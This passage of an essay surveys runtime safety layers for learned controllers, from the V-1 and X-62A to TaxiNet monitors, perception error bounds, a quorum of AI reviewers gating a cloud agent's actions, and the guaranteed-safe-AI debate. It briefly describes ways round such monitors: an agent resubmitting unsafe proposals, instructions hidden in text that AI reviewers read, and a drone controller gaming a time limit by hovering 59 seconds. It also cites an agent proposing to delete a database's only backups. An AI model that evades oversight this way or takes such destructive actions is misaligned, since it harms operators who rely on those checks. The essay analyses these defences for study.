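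Equal assurance is the most demanding of these rules, because it prevents engineers from guarding an unproved network with an equally unproved monitor. Engineers still have to produce the difficult evidence, but the standard saves work by requiring it for a small program that stays the same when the network changes.

Two of the standard's other examples use very different backups. In a small aircraft whose autopilot keeps learning in flight, a fixed backup takes over first, and the pilot can then disengage the autopilot or take the controls. On a German cargo drone, the backup ends the flight if the drone leaves its permitted area, so that it cannot fly over people.

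The safety pilot was the final backup on the X-62A. Nagarajan and colleagues note that test programmes for autonomous vehicles commonly rely on one in this way.

### How well the aircraft match the comparison

The most relevant comparison with the V-1 would be an aircraft with a learned controller, a fixed layer that can override it, and nobody on board to take over. The public record on aircraft flown by learned controllers contains no clear example.

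| Aircraft | Learned controller | Overriding fixed layer | Pilot on board |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-1 | No | No | No |
| YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | No |
| Avenger with trained agents | Yes | Not disclosed | No |
| X-62A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| F-16 with Auto GCAS | No | Yes | Yes |

The X-62A comes closest, but it is a single aircraft, and its fixed layer only had to keep it under control until a test pilot took over. An uncrewed fighter would need a layer that could also find a safe place to go, and perhaps land there with a damaged wing or a failed sensor. The safety pilot could also disengage an agent because something looked wrong, even if all 200 measurements were within their limits, and no short set of rules replaces that judgement.

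I think the V-1 comparison holds up well for the command-following role. Modern designers have again put a self-contained flight controller underneath whatever chooses the route, and the mid-flight switch shows one practical advantage of doing so. The support for the overriding role comes from Auto GCAS and the safety trips, which were not derived from the V-1.

A more informative test would be to give an uncrewed jet deliberately faulty mission software and publish every intervention by the flight software. Sha and colleagues did something similar with their pendulum in the 1990s, letting the audience insert the bugs.

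## When safety depends on what a camera shows

The X-62A's safety trips, like the V-1's autopilot, rely on instrument readings. A self-driving car may need to detect whether a person is on the road, which no instrument measures directly. It usually does this with a neural network trained to recognise people in camera images, so any fixed-logic layer that uses the network's output inherits its errors.

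Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s². It needs 40 metres to stop, so the layer brakes when the nearest person is 40 metres away. If the network overestimates that distance by 15 metres, the layer brakes when the person is only 25 metres away, and the car hits them at about 12 m/s (44 km/h). If the network misses the person altogether, the layer doesn't brake. In both cases the rule works as designed, as MCAS did with a false angle-of-attack reading.

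An instrument's errors are much easier to check than those of a system that interprets camera images. The dial on the V-1's barometer covered 300 millibars, and a technician could have compared it with a reference barometer at every mark. Even a greyscale image of 8 by 16 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has about 10³⁰⁸ possible versions, which is too many to check individually, and no one can specify in terms of pixels which of them show a person.

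In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), Cofer, an engineer at Collins Aerospace, writes that neural networks are good at perception, but that it is their hardest use to verify because of the networks' size and the requirements involved. He suggests that the first networks in highly critical roles should take only a few numerical sensor inputs with known ranges, not images. The V-1's instruments would have met that condition. Premise 2, that the task can be written in a few measured quantities, fails when a network estimates one of those quantities from an image.

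### Guarding a network that watches the centreline

Boeing's TaxiNet helps an aircraft follow the centreline of a runway. According to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), a neural network uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline and how far its heading is off. A hand-written controller turns these two numbers into a steering angle. This resembles a V-1 with a neural network in place of its compass. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline.

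Collins Aerospace worked with Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota on a safety layer for Boeing's taxiing platform, as part of a DARPA programme. The layer had to keep the aircraft on the runway or taxiway without stopping it unnecessarily. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes three conventional monitors that estimate the distance from the centreline:

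- **Satellite navigation.** This monitor adds up GPS velocity readings to track the aircraft's position. It is the preferred source.
- **Computer vision.** This one finds the painted line by detecting edges and patterns. The layer uses it when GPS is missing or less accurate, and also uses it to reset the GPS monitor's position.
- **Inertial sensors.** This one adds up measured accelerations, starting from the best estimate of the other two. The layer uses it only when both of them are unavailable.

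The resets matter because small errors accumulate. After a minute, a constant velocity error of 5 centimetres per second produces a position error of 3 metres, and a constant acceleration error of 0.01 m/s² produces one of 18 metres.

A selector picks the estimate with the highest confidence. A second program, the contingency manager, predicts where the aircraft would stop and orders it to continue normally, slow down or halt. Slowing down gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, and it also shortens the stopping distance. If an aircraft brakes at 2 m/s² while heading 10 degrees away from the centreline, it drifts 4.3 metres sideways stopping from 10 m/s, but 1.1 metres stopping from 5 m/s.

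Another monitor checks whether the camera image resembles the network's training data. If the image does, the aircraft can resume after temporarily slowing or stopping.

The team generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, with proofs that the programs were correct. Those proofs do not cover the accuracy of the monitors' estimates.

To test the layer, the team deliberately trained two versions of the network badly. They trained one only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon, and trained the other only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. In both demonstrations the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Cofer presents individual runs without failure rates, so the results show that the design can keep an aircraft safe when its network is badly trained, but not how reliably.

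### Can the monitors be simpler than the network?

Cofer raises this as a potential problem for the whole approach. If a monitor or a backup is as hard to verify as the network, adding it gains little.

The monitors for a runway edge can be much simpler. The edge does not move, and stopping is usually a safe response at taxiing speed. The layer has a runway database, and GPS can locate the aircraft without interpreting an image. Auto GCAS likewise compares a measured position with a stored map.

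A map does not show a person who walks onto the runway, so a monitor for people would need its own way to detect them. If it used another neural network, engineers would have two networks to verify, and the second might miss the same people as the first, especially if both had learned from similar images.

### A limit on every approval rule

Better software can't always solve this problem, because the sensors may not provide enough information to tell a safe scene from an unsafe one. Wan and colleagues prove a limit that applies to any layer, whether people wrote it or a computer learned it.

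Take an action that is safe in one scene and unsafe in another, such as driving on when a dark shape ahead is either a shadow or a person. Three numbers describe the layer's situation:

- α is the permitted risk of wrongful approval, meaning the probability that the layer approves something unsafe when the shape is a person.
- β is the rate of wrongful refusal, meaning the probability that the layer refuses to let the car drive on when the shape is a shadow.
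- δ measures how well the layer's information distinguishes the scenes. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two scenes give to any set of sensor readings. It is 0 if the readings are equally likely in both scenes, and 1 if some test always separates them.

The theorem is

α + β + δ ≥ 1.

When the shape is a person, the layer approves driving on with probability at most α. Its decision depends only on its sensor readings and perhaps its own random numbers, so changing the person to a shadow raises the probability of approval by at most δ. The layer therefore approves driving past a shadow with probability at most α + δ. That probability is also 1 − β, which proves the inequality.

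If α is 0.01 and δ is 0.2, the layer can approve driving past a shadow at most 21 per cent of the time. To approve it 95 per cent of the time at the same risk, it would need a δ of at least 0.94.

Even 21 per cent may be optimistic. Suppose that in 20 per cent of shadow scenes the camera detects a road marking that a person would have hidden, and that all other readings are the same for a shadow as for a person. A layer that always approves when the camera detects the marking, and approves one time in a hundred otherwise, will approve 20.8 per cent of shadow scenes, close to the limit.

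Suppose instead that the layer receives only a recogniser's output, which is "clear" for 90 per cent of shadows and 70 per cent of people. The two rates again differ by 0.2, but any "clear" could now come from a scene with a person in it. To keep the risk at 0.01, the layer can approve only one "clear" in 70, so it approves 1.3 per cent of shadow scenes.

A better recogniser helps only if the images contain information that the old one discarded. More images may help too. Wan and colleagues show that for sensors with independent, normally distributed noise, the upper limit on δ grows with the square root of the number of readings. If two scenes differ by a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, δ is at most 0.05 after one reading and at most 0.5 after a hundred. But a recogniser that mistakes dark clothing for shadow may repeat the mistake in every frame, so a hundred frames could give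 the layer little more information than one. More readings don't help at all if the two scenes produce identical readings. A V-1's instruments, for example, gave the same readings whether it was on course or a steady wind had blown it off course.

The separation theorem still holds, because a layer can keep its guarantee by refusing whenever it is unsure, at the cost of usefulness.

### Acting safely without settling the question

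Wan and colleagues leave open the possibility that such machines can operate safely. A designer can sometimes prevent the ambiguous case from arising. On a fenced railway with no crossings, for example, the safety case might assume that no pedestrians are on the track. The layer then doesn't have to tell a person from a shadow, but the guarantee depends on the fence keeping people out.

The layer can also restrict the machine to actions that are safe whether the dark shape is a shadow or a person standing still. Ignoring reaction time, a car that brakes at 5 m/s² can stop before a shape 30 metres ahead from any speed up to about 17 m/s. If it has already slowed to 10 m/s at that distance, it can stop with 20 metres to spare. As the car approaches, its camera may get a clearer view of the shape.

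If no such action exists, the backup takes over, but the backup must also be safe in every possible case. An aircraft can usually stop safely on a quiet taxiway, but stopping on a runway could put it in the path of a landing aircraft.

### A simpler sensor for obstacles

Designers can also raise δ by adding a sensor that separates the cases better. In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) use lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, to check a neural network that detects objects around a self-driving car. They argue that to avoid a collision, a car needs to know that something is there and how far away it is, but not what it is. In one of the four fatal crashes they list, the car's software ignored a pedestrian's presence because it kept changing how it classified the person.

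Their check uses a hand-written algorithm that works upwards from the lowest laser beam, calculating the slope between neighbouring points where the beams land. The slope is close to zero on a flat road and close to 90 degrees on the back of a lorry. A change of more than 10 degrees marks the start of an obstacle. The rule is simple enough for Bansal and colleagues to prove which heights of obstacle it detects at each distance. An obstacle must also be wide enough for a beam to hit it, about 18 centimetres at 75 metres for the lidar in their example.

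This is a good answer to Cofer's question, because the check is far simpler than the network it guards. But the proof assumes that the beams return. Extremely reflective, absorbent or transparent surfaces can break that assumption, and bad weather shortens the range. Bansal and colleagues estimate that haze reduces the range by a factor of 10 and dense fog by a factor of 100.

With a clear range of 75 metres and braking at 5 m/s², a car could stop for a stationary obstacle from up to 99 km/h, ignoring reaction time. In haze, with a range of 7.5 metres, it could stop only from speeds up to 31 km/h. In dense fog the range would be 75 centimetres. The algorithm needs a beam to hit the ground in front of the obstacle, but the main lidar's lowest beam reaches the ground 6.7 metres away, so the check would fail unless the car had other sensors mounted lower down.

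A layer that ignores what an object is might make the car brake for a harmless cardboard box. Lidar distances also cannot show whether a traffic light is red. For many such tasks the layer still needs a camera and a recogniser, so engineers try to put limits on the recogniser's errors.

### GUARDIAN and the limits of an error bound

*GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) applies this approach to a simulated taxiing task like Boeing's. The aircraft moves at 5 m/s and must stay within 10 metres of the centreline. A network estimates its position and heading from images of 8 by 16 pixels, and an attacker can change each pixel value by up to 0.021.

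Every tenth of a second, the filter does the following:

1. It takes the image and considers every version of it that an attack of the permitted strength could have altered.
2. A verification program calculates guaranteed upper and lower limits on the network's output across all those versions.
3. The filter widens these limits by the network's known maximum error, which gives a region that contains the aircraft's true position and heading.
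4. Like the layer of Wan and colleagues, it passes the proposed steering angle only if that angle is safe from every point in the region, here even with the worst permitted disturbance.
5. Otherwise it chooses the steering angle with the best worst-case result.

Without the filter, an attack drove the aircraft off the runway, but the filter kept it on from the same starting point. Rober and colleagues also simulated 100,000 paths consistent with the information available to the filter, and all of them stayed on the runway. Each step took about 0.032 seconds, well within the 0.1 seconds available.

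Around 233 metres down the runway, the estimated region of possible positions extended past the runway's edge, so the filter could not rule out that the aircraft had already left it. The filter commanded a full right turn. This was the correct response at every position in the region that needed one, so the filter did not need the aircraft's exact position. If the region had reached both edges, a right turn could have steered the aircraft off the runway from the right edge. The proof therefore requires the region to be small enough that one turn direction is safe throughout it, and the filter has to check this while the aircraft is moving.

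The proof also takes the network's maximum error and the strength of the attack as given. Rober and colleagues propose measuring and verifying the error after training. But if snow hides the centreline and the calibration images showed only clear runways, the error may exceed that maximum, and the true position may lie outside the region. Realistic images are also harder to handle, because a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels contains about 6,000 times as many numbers as one of GUARDIAN's, and verification takes longer for larger networks.

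*VISION-SLS* (Leeman, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) does use images of that size, but estimates its error limits from examples instead of proving them. For a simulated car with an overhead camera, limits based on 50 examples covered the true error in 91.4 per cent of test positions. This rose to 99 per cent with 500 examples and stayed there with 1,500. The limits vary with position, so the controller can steer around places where the camera's view is poor. It broke a safety constraint in 1.6 per cent of 750 runs, compared with 6.5 per cent for a controller planned as if its observations were perfect. Leeman and colleagues warn that the limits are most reliable near the conditions in which they collected the examples.

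Learned limits on perception error can fail in the situations where they are most needed. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) tested a simulated cruise control that used networks to find the lane and the vehicle ahead in various weather conditions. They trained another network to estimate the range of states that could have produced each observation, and made the car act on the riskiest one. For example, if the vehicle ahead might be anywhere from 24 to 36 metres away, the car would behave as if it were 24. This prevented a safety violation in 33 of 45 previously unsafe scenarios and lengthened journeys by only 2.8 per cent on average. Miao and colleagues attribute the other 12 failures to cases in which the estimated range did not always contain the true state.

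### Guessing what a person will do

A camera can show a person clearly without revealing their intentions. In *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, Hu (2026) studies a simulated car that meets someone crossing the road. The person may be a pedestrian, who moves at up to 2 m/s, or a Segway rider, who can reach 8 m/s. Either may be heading for any of nine places. The car assigns a probability to each possibility and updates it as the person moves. Once the probability of a Segway falls below 0.2, the safety filter stops accounting for one.

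Discarding unlikely cases makes the car much more useful. In 1,000 trials, the car completed its task 99.8 per cent of the time, compared with 37.6 per cent when it used a filter that ignored what it could learn about the person. It was also safer, avoiding failure in 94.3 per cent of trials, compared with 77.7 per cent with the other filter.

Failures were much more common when the car guessed wrongly. In a larger test of 20,000 encounters, the person moved in a way the car had not expected in 475 cases, and 338 of these (71 per cent) ended in a safety failure. Only about 0.5 per cent of the other encounters did. Hu then used a classifier to exclude starting situations in which the car was likely to guess wrongly, so that the car would hand those to a human or a more cautious backup. This raised the certified level of safety from 97.34 to 99.21 per cent. In a new set of 20,000 encounters,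 107 failures remained, and the car had guessed wrongly in 101 of them.

These figures are statistical and apply to one simulated opponent, so they might not hold for a person who behaves differently. The filter is also a neural network rather than a fixed-logic layer. The opponent had learned to move ambiguously, which kept the car's probabilities close to even and made it harder for the car to rule out the wrong possibilities in time.

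## When the goal cannot be written as limits on measurements

Suppose a company tells a delivery drone to take a parcel to a customer without endangering or alarming anyone. Even if perfect sensors gave the exact positions of the drone and everyone nearby, a fixed layer could not enforce the instruction until somebody turned it into limits on measurements, and there is no unit for alarm. The V-1's crews did not have this problem, because a course, a pressure and a count described everything the autopilot had to do.

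### What a fixed layer could check on a delivery drone

The table splits the instruction into separate requirements, with round numbers for illustration.

| Requirement | Possible rule | What the rule would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fly at a moderate speed | At most 15 m/s | Nothing, if the reading is right |
| Fly at a suitable height | 30 to 100 m, except at the delivery point | Nothing, if the reading is right |
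| Stay out of forbidden areas | Position outside the boundaries on a map | Areas missing from the map |
| Do not endanger people | At least 10 m from everyone but the customer | A cyclist who swerves to avoid the drone |
| Give the parcel to the right person | Release it only after receiving a code | A thief with the customer's phone |
| Do not alarm anyone | At most 60 seconds near any window | A resident who is frightened after five |

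The rules for speed, height and forbidden areas resemble the jet's floor, and a Simplex monitor or a barrier-function filter could enforce them. Distance is only a rough measure of danger, even if the drone measures it perfectly. Ten metres may be too close to a nervous horse and its rider. The distance rule also needs an exception for the customer, so it depends on the drone identifying the right person.

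Alarm depends on what people think the drone is doing. A flight past a window at a given speed, height and position might amuse one resident and terrify another who has a stalker.

Errors in learned perception are a separate problem. Engineers cannot define a person in terms of pixels, but they can easily write that the drone must never hit one. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that designers can sometimes specify the safety of a whole machine when they cannot specify what its parts should do. When the requirement concerns alarm, it is hard to write even for the whole machine.

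A designer can limit a substitute measure, such as time spent near a window. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that such a measure may track harm well in normal conditions but stop doing so once a system optimises against it, an effect called Goodhart's law. For example, under a one-minute limit, a drone whose learned controller gains from waiting near a house could hover for 59 seconds, leave, and return a minute later. The designer could add an hourly limit, but a second drone could then take over from the first. Each gap is easy to close once somebody notices it, but nobody can show that all the gaps have been found.

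Even a complete set of rules would not make the goal a good one. The drone could obey every rule in the table and correctly deliver a stalker's parcel to someone who moved house to escape him. Similarly, the proof that the V-1's heading error shrinks to zero would apply equally to a mail plane, and better control would have made the V-1 a deadlier weapon.

### Checking whether a mission can still succeed

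Some goals that seem too broad for a fixed layer can be partly written down. Suppose the drone has 20 minutes of battery left and needs 8 minutes to reach the customer and 9 to fly home. A four-minute detour through empty sky would break no limit on speed, height or distance, but it would leave the drone a minute short of home. A layer that checks the mission as well as the safety of the flight would reject this detour, which a safety check alone would allow.

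In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) built a monitor of this second type for a simulated car. They define a mission by the checkpoints the car must visit, a goal region, restricted regions and a remaining fuel budget. Before the car carries out a command, the monitor predicts the car's next few states. The command passes only if, in every predicted state, the car is within its driving limits and can still complete the mission. Otherwise a fallback controller slows the car and keeps it in its lane.

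To test the monitor, the researchers made the car's planner skip checkpoints, enter restricted regions or waste the budget. They tested each method on the same 108 runs.

| Monitor | Missions completed | Mission faults detected | Restricted-region violations per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 0% | 0.31 |
| Simplex, driving safety only | 44% | 0% | 0.31 |
| Mission rules, present state only | 44% | 41% | 0.29 |
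| Mission rules, predicted states | 73% | 59% | 0.15 |

The Simplex layer did not improve the success rate, because skipping a checkpoint can still be safe driving. A monitor that checked the mission rules against only the present state did not help either, because it often detected faults too late. The vehicle completed 52 per cent of missions with a monitor that predicted one step ahead, and 72 per cent with one that predicted four steps ahead. The four-step monitor also intervened less than a third as often.

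The method also worked with a learned controller. Tsai and Hariri took a network already trained to drive on a simulated highway and, without retraining it, used it as the source of commands. In 36 runs of each arrangement, the network completed 28 per cent of missions alone and 75 per cent with the monitor.

The fallback had taken over in all 30 of the remaining failed runs that Tsai and Hariri analysed, and 24 of those runs included a failure of driving safety. They conclude that the main weakness was the fallback's limited ability to recover, although the monitor detected the fault late or not at all in nine runs. They give no proof that slowing down and keeping to the lane is safe in dense traffic, so this fallback lacks the guarantee that a Simplex backup controller is supposed to have.

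The monitor also rejected some good commands, at a rate of 1 to 11 per cent in runs without faults, depending on how far ahead it looked. The published averages could all have come from only six runs per setting, so they are weak evidence about which setting is best.

A similar monitor could help the drone reach the right address with enough battery to return, because its location and battery level can be measured. But the drone would still complete its mission even if it frightened everyone along the route.

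### A fixed procedure around fallible judgements

If nobody can write a rule for a harmful action, a designer can ask someone to judge each proposed action and use fixed logic to enforce the verdict. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) applies this idea to AI agents that manage cloud computing systems. In one example, an agent needs to free disk space. It finds a folder called "active" among the backups, misunderstands the name, and proposes to delete the only copies that could be used to restore the database. Ordinary access rules allow the deletion because the agent has permission to delete files and the command is correctly written.

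Under their scheme, the agent cannot carry out the deletion itself. The steps are:

1. The agent submits the proposed change, the conditions that must still hold afterwards, and the evidence it used.
2. A fixed formula scores how serious a mistake would be. The score rises if the change affects many resources, is hard to undo or touches sensitive data, and also if the evidence is thin.
3. A fixed procedure selects two, four or seven AI reviewers, depending on the score. They run on different models and have different roles, such as database administrator or security auditor. They can read the relevant data but cannot change anything.
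4. Each reviewer votes and signs its vote.
5. A gate checks the signatures, the choice of reviewers and the result. Only the gate can start the change.

The proposal needs enough weighted approval to pass:

Σ *w*ᵢ·*c*ᵢ ≥ τ,

where the sum covers the reviewers who approve. The weight *w*ᵢ reflects a reviewer's record in the field, *c*ᵢ is its confidence after correction for past errors, and the threshold τ rises with the seriousness score. For example, four reviewers with weights of 1 and confidences of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 give a total of 3.2. With a threshold of 3, the change passes if all four approve, but fails if any one of them objects. A confident objection from a reviewer in a critical role blocks the change whatever the total.

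He and Yu tested the scheme on 250 safe and 120 unsafe invented scenarios, each run five times.

| Method | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| One AI agent checking its own proposal | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Several reviewers using one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Full scheme | 0.3% | 3.1% |

The 0.3 per cent is about two approvals in 600 trials. Adding reviewers that used the same model did not help, because they tended to make the same mistakes. He and Yu separately calculated that unsafe approvals would rise to 8.4 per cent if the errors of the full scheme's reviewers were completely correlated.

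The fixed part of this design supports a proof that, if the gate controls every route to the system and its keys stay secret, no change can happen without valid votes from the selected reviewers. The quality of those votes remains a matter of probability, and He and Yu say they offer no mathematical guarantee of safety. An attacker might also hide instructions to the reviewers in the text they read, a risk that the design reduces but does not remove. Repeated attempts are a danger here too. If the errors were independent, an agent that submitted 100 unsafe proposals would have a 26 per cent chance of getting at least one through.

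The choice of scenarios also limits what the result shows about goals that are hard to specify. He and Yu labelled each scenario safe or unsafe by applying written conditions to its outcome, such as whether a usable backup remained, and left the 30 ambiguous test scenarios out of the main results. The reviewers therefore did well on cases where somebody could write down the right answer. That is useful, since the simpler policy rules missed a third of the unsafe changes, but it is weaker evidence about judgements such as whether a flight would alarm someone.

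The reviewers would also be slow for a drone. Their median decision times ranged from 1.45 to 4.12 seconds, and a drone flying at 15 m/s covers 22 to 62 metres in that time. They could review a route before take-off, but a faster layer would have to handle a person who steps into the drone's path.

### Letting AI models draft the requirements

AI models could also draft the missing rules. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes that large, general-purpose models do this using regulations, accident reports and engineering documents. Formal checks, tests and human reviewers would then decide which drafts to accept.

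These checks catch different mistakes. Suppose a model drafts two rules for the drone, "stay at least 30 metres above any private garden" and "lower the parcel to the customer's lawn from 5 metres". A consistency checker can prove that the drone cannot obey both. A simulation might show that a third rule, to stop whenever a person is within 10 metres, would leave the drone stuck above a busy street. Neither check can determine whether 10 metres is what the regulator meant by "a safe distance". Zheng and colleagues use that phrase as an example of a requirement that becomes precise only when someone specifies the context, and they warn that a correctly formed rule may still omit an important exception.

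People therefore still have to compare the draft with its purpose. He and Yu note that operators who review dozens of harmless requests an hour start approving them carelessly. Reviewing a rule once, before thousands of flights, takes much less work than reviewing every action, so it seems a better use of human attention. Zheng and colleagues also want each rule to be traceable to its source and to the tests and monitors that depend on it, which would help engineers correct all of them when the rule is wrong.

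Rules that are sensible separately can also work badly together. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (Belter and Głąbowski, 2026) describes telephone networks in which one controller increases data speeds while another saves energy. Both controllers may do their jobs correctly while the service as a whole gets worse.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues set out the most ambitious plan for extending fixed checks to powerful AI. They argue that testing cannot give enough confidence in such systems, because testers may miss a failure that an adversary later finds. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, for example, and users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A "guaranteed safe" system would instead have three parts:

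- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world
- a specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or proves a limit on the probability that it does not.

For the jet in the earlier examples, the equations of motion are the world model, the floor is the specification, and the program that works backwards from failure is the verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend this approach to self-driving cars, household robots and medical diagnosis. They rank specifications from level 0, where there is none, to level 7, which would encode everything humans might want in every context. The jet's floor is at level 3, a hand-written rule for a limited property.

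They acknowledge that "harm" is vague and that people disagree about borderline cases, but reply that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the system should do. They also allow for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof covering *n* steps supports a confidence of (1 − ε)*ⁿ*. With an error rate of one in a thousand, that confidence falls to 37 per cent after 1,000 steps.

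Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that anyone who tries to solve the problem with a world model and a specification has "just moved it around a bit", because somebody must still show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, supports formal verification as one method among several but thinks its advocates overstate what it can do.

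A commenter on Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* gives an example of where specification fails. A programmer can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions, because that requirement concerns only the program's own behaviour. But the program might also trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database through a series of ordinary, permitted requests. To write a requirement that rules this out, the programmer would have to know every way the program could harm any other system. Human bodies and societies are harder to describe than databases, so a requirement not to harm them would be even harder to write.

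Ammann (2025), a co-author of the plan, defends a narrower version of it in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She argues that a world model can be useful without being exact, as long as its limits are true. For the V-1, a true limit of 20 km/h on the forecast's error would have been enough to prove that the sideways drift in the earlier example could not exceed 7.5 km. She also suggests using Black-Box Simplex to reduce what the verifier has to prove.

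Ammann concedes that the method is a poor fit for chatbots, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally. She recommends it for well-understood systems such as electricity grids and supply chains. A critic who attended the workshop where the original paper was drafted replied that this was the problem with the whole case, because its advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to argue that guarantees are feasible, but near-future general AI to argue that they are necessary. Another commenter asked how anyone could write a specification that stops an AI from exploiting human psychology, or find true limits on how people might respond to it.

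I find the critics more convincing on open-ended harm. In the discussion of Dickson's post, Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the original paper, predicted that AI would soon make proofs of safety properties quick and cheap to produce. AI systems have since become very good at writing machine-checked proofs, which makes the plan more practical wherever a specification exists. But better theorem proving does not answer the critics, because it does not show whether users have specified the right thing.

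### Limiting damage without defining good behaviour

The two sides are closer on narrower limits. An earlier paper by Omohundro and the physicist Max Tegmark proposed that DNA synthesis machines should require proof that a sequence is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds estimated that this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro replied that the machine would only need to check a list of permitted sequences, which a biosafety board could draw up. A fixed layer can do that check. The board would still have to make the difficult judgement of which sequences are safe, and the machine would refuse harmless sequences that the board had not yet considered.

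Dalrymple and colleagues list similar rules that need no elaborate specification, such as requiring computer chips to work only in a permitted place, stop after a set time or respond to a remote off switch. These rules limit what a system can do if it behaves badly, without defining good behaviour.

The same approach works for physical force. A drone and parcel weighing 3 kg together, flying at 10 m/s, carry an energy of

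½ × 3 × 10² = 150 joules.

Halving a 3-kilogram drone's speed from 10 to 5 metres per second cuts its kinetic energy from 150 to 37.5 joules, whatever its learned controller is trying to do. The designer does not have to define "endanger" to know that the slower drone will hit people less hard. But the speed limit applies only while the motors work. If they fail at a height of 30 metres, the drone reaches the ground with up to 3 × 9.8 × 30 ≈ 880 joules, so the designer also needs a limit on height above people, or a parachute.

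Spending limits have similar gaps. A cap of £50 per purchase does not limit an agent's total spending, because the agent can make a thousand purchases. A daily cap of £500 limits the total for each day, provided that the agent cannot open a second account or bypass the payment system. Even then, the cap does not limit the harm the agent can do, since a dangerous purchase may cost very little.

The limit must also cover the number of machines. Each V-1 could explode only once, but the casualties in Britain came from more than 10,000 launches. A company with 10,000 drones therefore needs limits on the whole fleet, such as how many may fly over one neighbourhood at once, as well as limits on each drone.
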